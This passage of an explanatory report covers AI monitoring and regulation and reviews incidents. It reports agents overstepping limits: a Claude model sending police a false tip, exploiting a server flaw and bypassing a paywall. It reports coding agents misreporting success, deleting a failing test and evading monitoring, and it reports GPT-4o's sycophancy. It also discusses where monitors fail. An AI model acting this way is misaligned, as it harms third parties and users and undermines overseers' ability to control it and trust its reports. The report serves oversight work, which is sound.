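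No court has ruled on whether these figures are right. If they are, the classifier detected the danger many times, and the failure came after detection. A rule that sent every message scoring above 90% to a human reviewer would have sent 23 messages. Counting flags for each user would have shown a steep rise over four months. According to the complaint, the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm. A system that judges each item alone can miss a danger that is obvious from the user's earlier messages.

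Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the family's complaint, which claims that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, directed the teen to safety resources or flagged messages for human review. In the family's account, as summarised by Fortune (2025), the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the chatbot responded adequately as well as about what caused his death. A system that suggests a helpline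 100 times without trying anything else is responding to the risk but not escalating it.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said that a small team already reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others, but that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls. If its systems detect that a teenager may be at risk, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents, but only if the family has linked their accounts.

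The case is still undecided. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December 2026, the number had reached 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

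### Which monitoring duties apply in December 2026

The Raines rely on general law, including product liability and negligence. Several newer laws require companies to monitor, log or report directly.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Records that would help show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Probably not yet binding in practice; sources disagree | A monitoring plan, the data collected, and changes made as a result |
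| EU: monitoring by deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Dated checks, and warnings sent to the provider |
| EU: logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to the same dates | At least six months of logs |
| EU: serious incidents, high-risk systems | Providers; deployers must inform them | Provider duty disputed; deployer duty postponed | The report, and a timeline of who knew what and when |
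| EU: serious incidents, largest general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | In force since August 2025 | Incident reports and corrective measures |
| EU: ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Providers and deployers | In force since 2 December 2026 | Tests of safeguards, misuse reports and fixes |
| California: companion chatbots | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | A published protocol and a count of crisis referrals |
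| New York City: bias audits | Employers and employment agencies | Enforced since July 2023 | The audit, its published summary and notices to candidates |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's monitoring rules apply mainly to high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people's credit, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary support chatbot normally falls into neither group. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

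Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, warn the provider of risks and suspend use if the system may be dangerous. The system must record events automatically, and both parties must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that normally deletes its traces after 30 days would therefore have to keep these logs longer.

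Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Jones Walker (2025) gives deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the incident. If monitoring reveals that a hiring tool illegally rejects women, that finding could start the reporting period, so the provider should record when its staff first saw the evidence. When the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead.

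The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties concerning logs and deployers. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply, because the regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both as applicable to one group of Annex I products since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says instead that incident reporting begins on the two later dates.

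The bank's reading seems stronger because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On that reading, Articles 72 and 73 do not yet apply to anyone, and some systems on sale today may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider of AI for medical devices should still take legal advice, since a regulator could adopt the stricter reading.

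Guidance is also late. The European Commission opened a consultation on Article 73 with draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, some time after May 2026. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers will need it because the Act requires monitoring for which NIST found no validated methods, as Gauci (2026) points out in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*.

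EU law already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission. Foo (2025) explained this rule before it took effect, in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes follow-up reports every four weeks, a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and a duty to keep the documents for at least five years. A company that only builds a chatbot on such a model does not normally become the model's provider.

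The other is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems designed to produce such material, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation mentions output controls, content classifiers and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Providers are also expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so legal compliance for an image generator now includes monitoring its outputs and acting on the results.

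### California and New York City

California's Senate Bill 243, as enacted in 2025, applies to operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish the protocol on its website. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

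From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report covers their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, so they need to be counting already. The count alone will be weak evidence of safety. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. A more useful internal record would also cover what happened after the first referral, such as whether the user kept describing a plan and whether a person reviewed the conversation.

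New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit calculates the same ratios as the four-fifths rule, for sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 60% and keep using the tool, although it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

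An annual audit can also miss a fault that begins a week later. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's review of the same companies had found one.

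## What monitoring has caught and what it has missed

Newspapers report AI faults that reach the public, but companies have little reason to publicise the ones they catch early. A list of known incidents therefore probably makes monitoring look worse than it is. Still, a few incidents are documented well enough to compare what could have been noticed at the time with what was noticed, by whom and when.

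### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A toxicity classifier would probably have scored most of these replies close to zero, because they were warm and polite.

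The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings probably misled OpenAI because the update's training had rewarded the model partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also looked at this kind of click when it compared the new version with the old one, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in that comparison.

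The fault was easy to measure for any team that thought to test for it. A team could send both versions a set of prompts in which the user describes a bad plan, such as putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and have an LLM judge check whether each reply mentions the risk. If the old version did so 80% of the time and the new one 50%, about 39 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

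OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and watched usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so staff edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't separate what its own measurements showed from what users told it, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, credits users' complaints with revealing the problem. Three days is fast for a fault that no test covered, although ChatGPT had by then given users a great many bad replies.

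### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

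Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's account of the "bad update", one of that year's three Grok incidents. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the software around the model accidentally restored some old instructions. xAI's staff found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the exchange engaging. Grok therefore echoed extremist posts from the same thread. Musk's explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, fits this account but leaves out the update that made it so compliant.

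Canary prompts sent on their own might have missed the fault, because it depended partly on what other people had already written in the thread. A classifier running on live posts should have caught it easily. Suppose a bot posts 10,000 replies an hour and a hate speech classifier normally flags one of them. If an update raised the flagged share to 1%, the classifier would flag 100 an hour, and an alarm set at ten flags in an hour would go off after about six minutes. The posts were public, so privacy rules did not prevent reading them.

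xAI says it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. On that account, Grok kept running for at least three hours after staff had noticed. The true figure may be higher. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025) puts Grok's last public reply at 5:43 p.m. At 6:08 p.m., about 19 hours after the update, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company was still taking posts down.

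Users probably noticed the posts before xAI did. In its statement that evening, xAI referred to "being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it identify problems quickly. It also said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that no effective check of this kind had been running.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026

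At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip began "I may have information regarding this case" and said the sender had seen a person who matched the description near the street named on the page. The website contained no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out.

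According to the police, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told them about it on 7 October. They hadn't known about the tip, which had gone to spam. No detective wasted time on it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

A moderation filter would have had no reason to flag the message. The same sentences would be harmless in a crime story or in a draft that nobody sends. The harm came from submitting the form, which a trace records as a tool call. Anthropic's instructions, which ABC News quotes, forbade logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but didn't forbid sending forms. Requiring a person's approval before the model sends data to any website that isn't on an approved list would have stopped the tip. Software can apply this rule without judging whether the message is true or polite.

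Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other actions that a classifier trained on abusive text would be unlikely to flag. Claude sometimes exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, and sometimes bypassed a restriction to reach data that normally required a fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before doing so. Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world impact. They happened during its own evaluations and internal work. Anthropic presumably had better access to those records than most deployers have to their customers' conversations, yet the false tip went unnoticed for ten weeks.

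A transcript may not show whether an action is real. Earlier in 2026, Claude models attacked outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected the models to the open internet. A reviewer who read only the transcript could have mistaken the attacks for part of the exercise. Network records would have shown that the attacks were real, because they record where each request went.

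The earliest of these attacks took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so the disclosure seems to have prompted the review. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done, so concealment by the model does not explain the delay.

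Anthropic has since started to check actions directly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October report, Anthropic also said that new tools had blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tried them on it. This is reassuring about those cases but less so about new ones, because engineers who build a tool after an incident already know what it has to recognise.

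### Problems that only live monitoring found

With the GPT-4o update, signals from real use revealed a problem that tests had missed. A clearer example is the "calculator hacking" that OpenAI's graders found in GPT-5.4's live traffic, at roughly 20 times the forecast rate. Users could hardly have found this fault themselves, because they saw only an ordinary answer.

Faults of this kind may be common in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from the research lab Transluce's own traffic. In about 2% of sessions the agent severely misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it made a severe attempt to evade monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of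 software tests deleted a failing test and told the user that the tests had been converted.

The agent's recorded reasoning mentioned deleting the test. A judge that read only the agent's positive final summary would have had no reason to doubt it, but one that compared the summary with the changed files could have caught the error. Transluce makes a tool for analysing such transcripts, so it has an interest in showing that they contain something worth finding. The example is still convincing because anyone can check the claim against the code. However, the study examined only finished sessions, so it shows that records can reveal these faults, but not that monitoring can stop them in time, which is harder.

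Live data can also show that a model behaves better than its tests suggest. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models in the study made the right decision less often in the tests.

The reason may be that models sometimes infer the wrong purpose for a test. The largest gaps occurred in models that most often stated an incorrect purpose. In an experiment, telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one changed them substantially, in opposite directions. A company that relied on such tests alone could therefore spend months correcting behaviour that rarely occurs in real use and miss a fault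 its tests don't cover, like GPT-4o's.

### Harm that a single reply doesn't show

OpenAI said in its initial statement about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Most monitoring has the same weakness because it scores one reply at a time. A model might show polite interest in someone's implausible theory in its first reply, encourage them in the twentieth, and advise them to resign and publish in the sixtieth, without any reply differing much from the one before it.

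CyberScoop mentions cases of "AI psychosis", in which people engage so deeply with a chatbot that they lose touch with reality. It also reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five scenarios involving users with obviously delusional ideas. Neither shows how common the problem is. But the risk is more than speculation, because OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

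Scoring whole conversations would help, but it takes more computation. If a judge rereads a 100-turn conversation after every turn, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 turns, compared with 100 if it reads each turn once. Rereading after every tenth turn reduces the total to 550. A team can reduce computation further by scoring only long conversations this way. It should also sample complete conversations, because a 1% random sample of individual replies has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both the first and the sixtieth reply of a given conversation.

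Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who reads it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a question about drug dosage, which may be innocent but carries a high risk of accidental harm. The correct dose for a healthy adult could be dangerous for a child or someone with liver disease. If the user mentions neither, the log won't show whether the reply helped the user or caused harm.

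The danger is sometimes visible in the prompt. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that, while GPT-4o's flattering version was live, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. Out of context, a line praising hunger could come from a poem, but a judge that also read the request could have recognised the danger. When users don't disclose such facts, a better classifier won't help much, and the chatbot may have to ask a question before it answers.

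False statements are hard to catch because they can look exactly like true ones. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1499* concerns a lawyer who reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Console to draft a court filing in a case about layoffs by the Trump administration. The filing contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, and the lawyer apologised to the judge. An invented quotation in good legal English would pass any toxicity filter, and an LLM judge without access to the cases could not verify it. A program that searched the text of each cited case for the quoted words would have found the error in seconds. Such a check takes little computation once it is built, but legal and medical products need different checks, and a general chatbot can't have one for every subject.

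The harm in that case also came after the conversation had ended, when the lawyer filed the document. The same applies to bad medical or financial advice and to a deleted software test, which may matter only when the code fails months later. To learn about such harm, a deployer has to collect information from outside the chat, such as complaints, refunds, corrections or a follow-up survey, and link it to the chatbot's reply. Short retention periods can prevent this. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and customers take six weeks to discover that the advice they followed was bad, the company can't check what the chatbot told them.

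### Rare events and systems without monitors

Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the four incidents in which its models reached the open internet. A random sample would probably have missed all four. If the incidents left ten transcripts in total, a 1% sample, or nearly five million transcripts, would have had just under a 10% chance of including any of them. Scanning every transcript avoids this problem, but it works only if someone has decided what to look for. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure had given it a good idea of that.

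With enough traffic, monitoring can estimate how often uncommon behaviour occurs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or 2 in a million. At that rate, a service producing ten million outputs a day could still have up to 20 cases daily. The figure includes only outputs the monitor recognised as dishonest, so the true rate could be higher.

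Determined users can also evade classifiers, so a low rate of flags says little about people who are trying to avoid them.

Some outputs are never monitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors give feedback on model replies. Anthropic overlooked these platforms in its February 2026 risk report, which called the risk from its models very low, and has since raised that assessment to low. More accurate filters would have made no difference to these chats. A deployer can look for such gaps by comparing the number of replies its provider bills for with the number its monitors scored.

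A few contractors also exploited a flaw in the same platforms to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access only through an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

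### Whether partial monitoring is good enough

Monitoring can be useful even when it misses most failures. Suppose a faulty prompt makes a chatbot insult 100 customers a day, and a classifier has only a 10% chance of recognising each insult. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. An engineer may need only a few examples to find the cause, and fixing it also prevents insults that the classifier would have missed.

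This argument assumes that someone recognises the true flags among the false ones. In the earlier threshold example, a classifier wrongly flagged 9,990 harmless replies a month, or about 330 a day. Ten more flags would fall within the ordinary daily variation, so a chart of the total would show nothing unusual. A reviewer who read 50 of that day's flags would probably see one or two of the ten insults. For frequent and recognisable harms, the argument holds as long as people read some of the flagged replies.

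Grok's posts were frequent and easy to recognise, so the slow response is hard to excuse. GPT-4o's flattery was also frequent, but OpenAI had no measure that would detect it. The table shows how a problem's frequency and how easy it is to recognise affect which safeguard is likely to work.

| | Easy to recognise | Hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Hate speech from a faulty update: an alarm on the rate of flags | Flattery: a judge written for that fault, plus user complaints |
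| Rare | A form sent to the police: a rule that stops the action until a person approves it | Dangerous encouragement late in a long conversation: limits on what the product does, and a way to reach human help |

The defence is much weaker for rare, severe harms. If a harmful action happens once, a classifier that recognises 90% of such actions has a one in ten chance of missing it. There may be no second case to learn from, and finding the first one afterwards doesn't undo it. Late detection does have some value. Anthropic eventually found the false tip, so it could inform the police and build a tool to block similar actions, but by then detectives could have spent ten weeks looking for a suspect whom Claude had invented.

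For harms of this kind, restricting what a model can do is safer than relying on monitoring to detect harm afterwards. In October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these".
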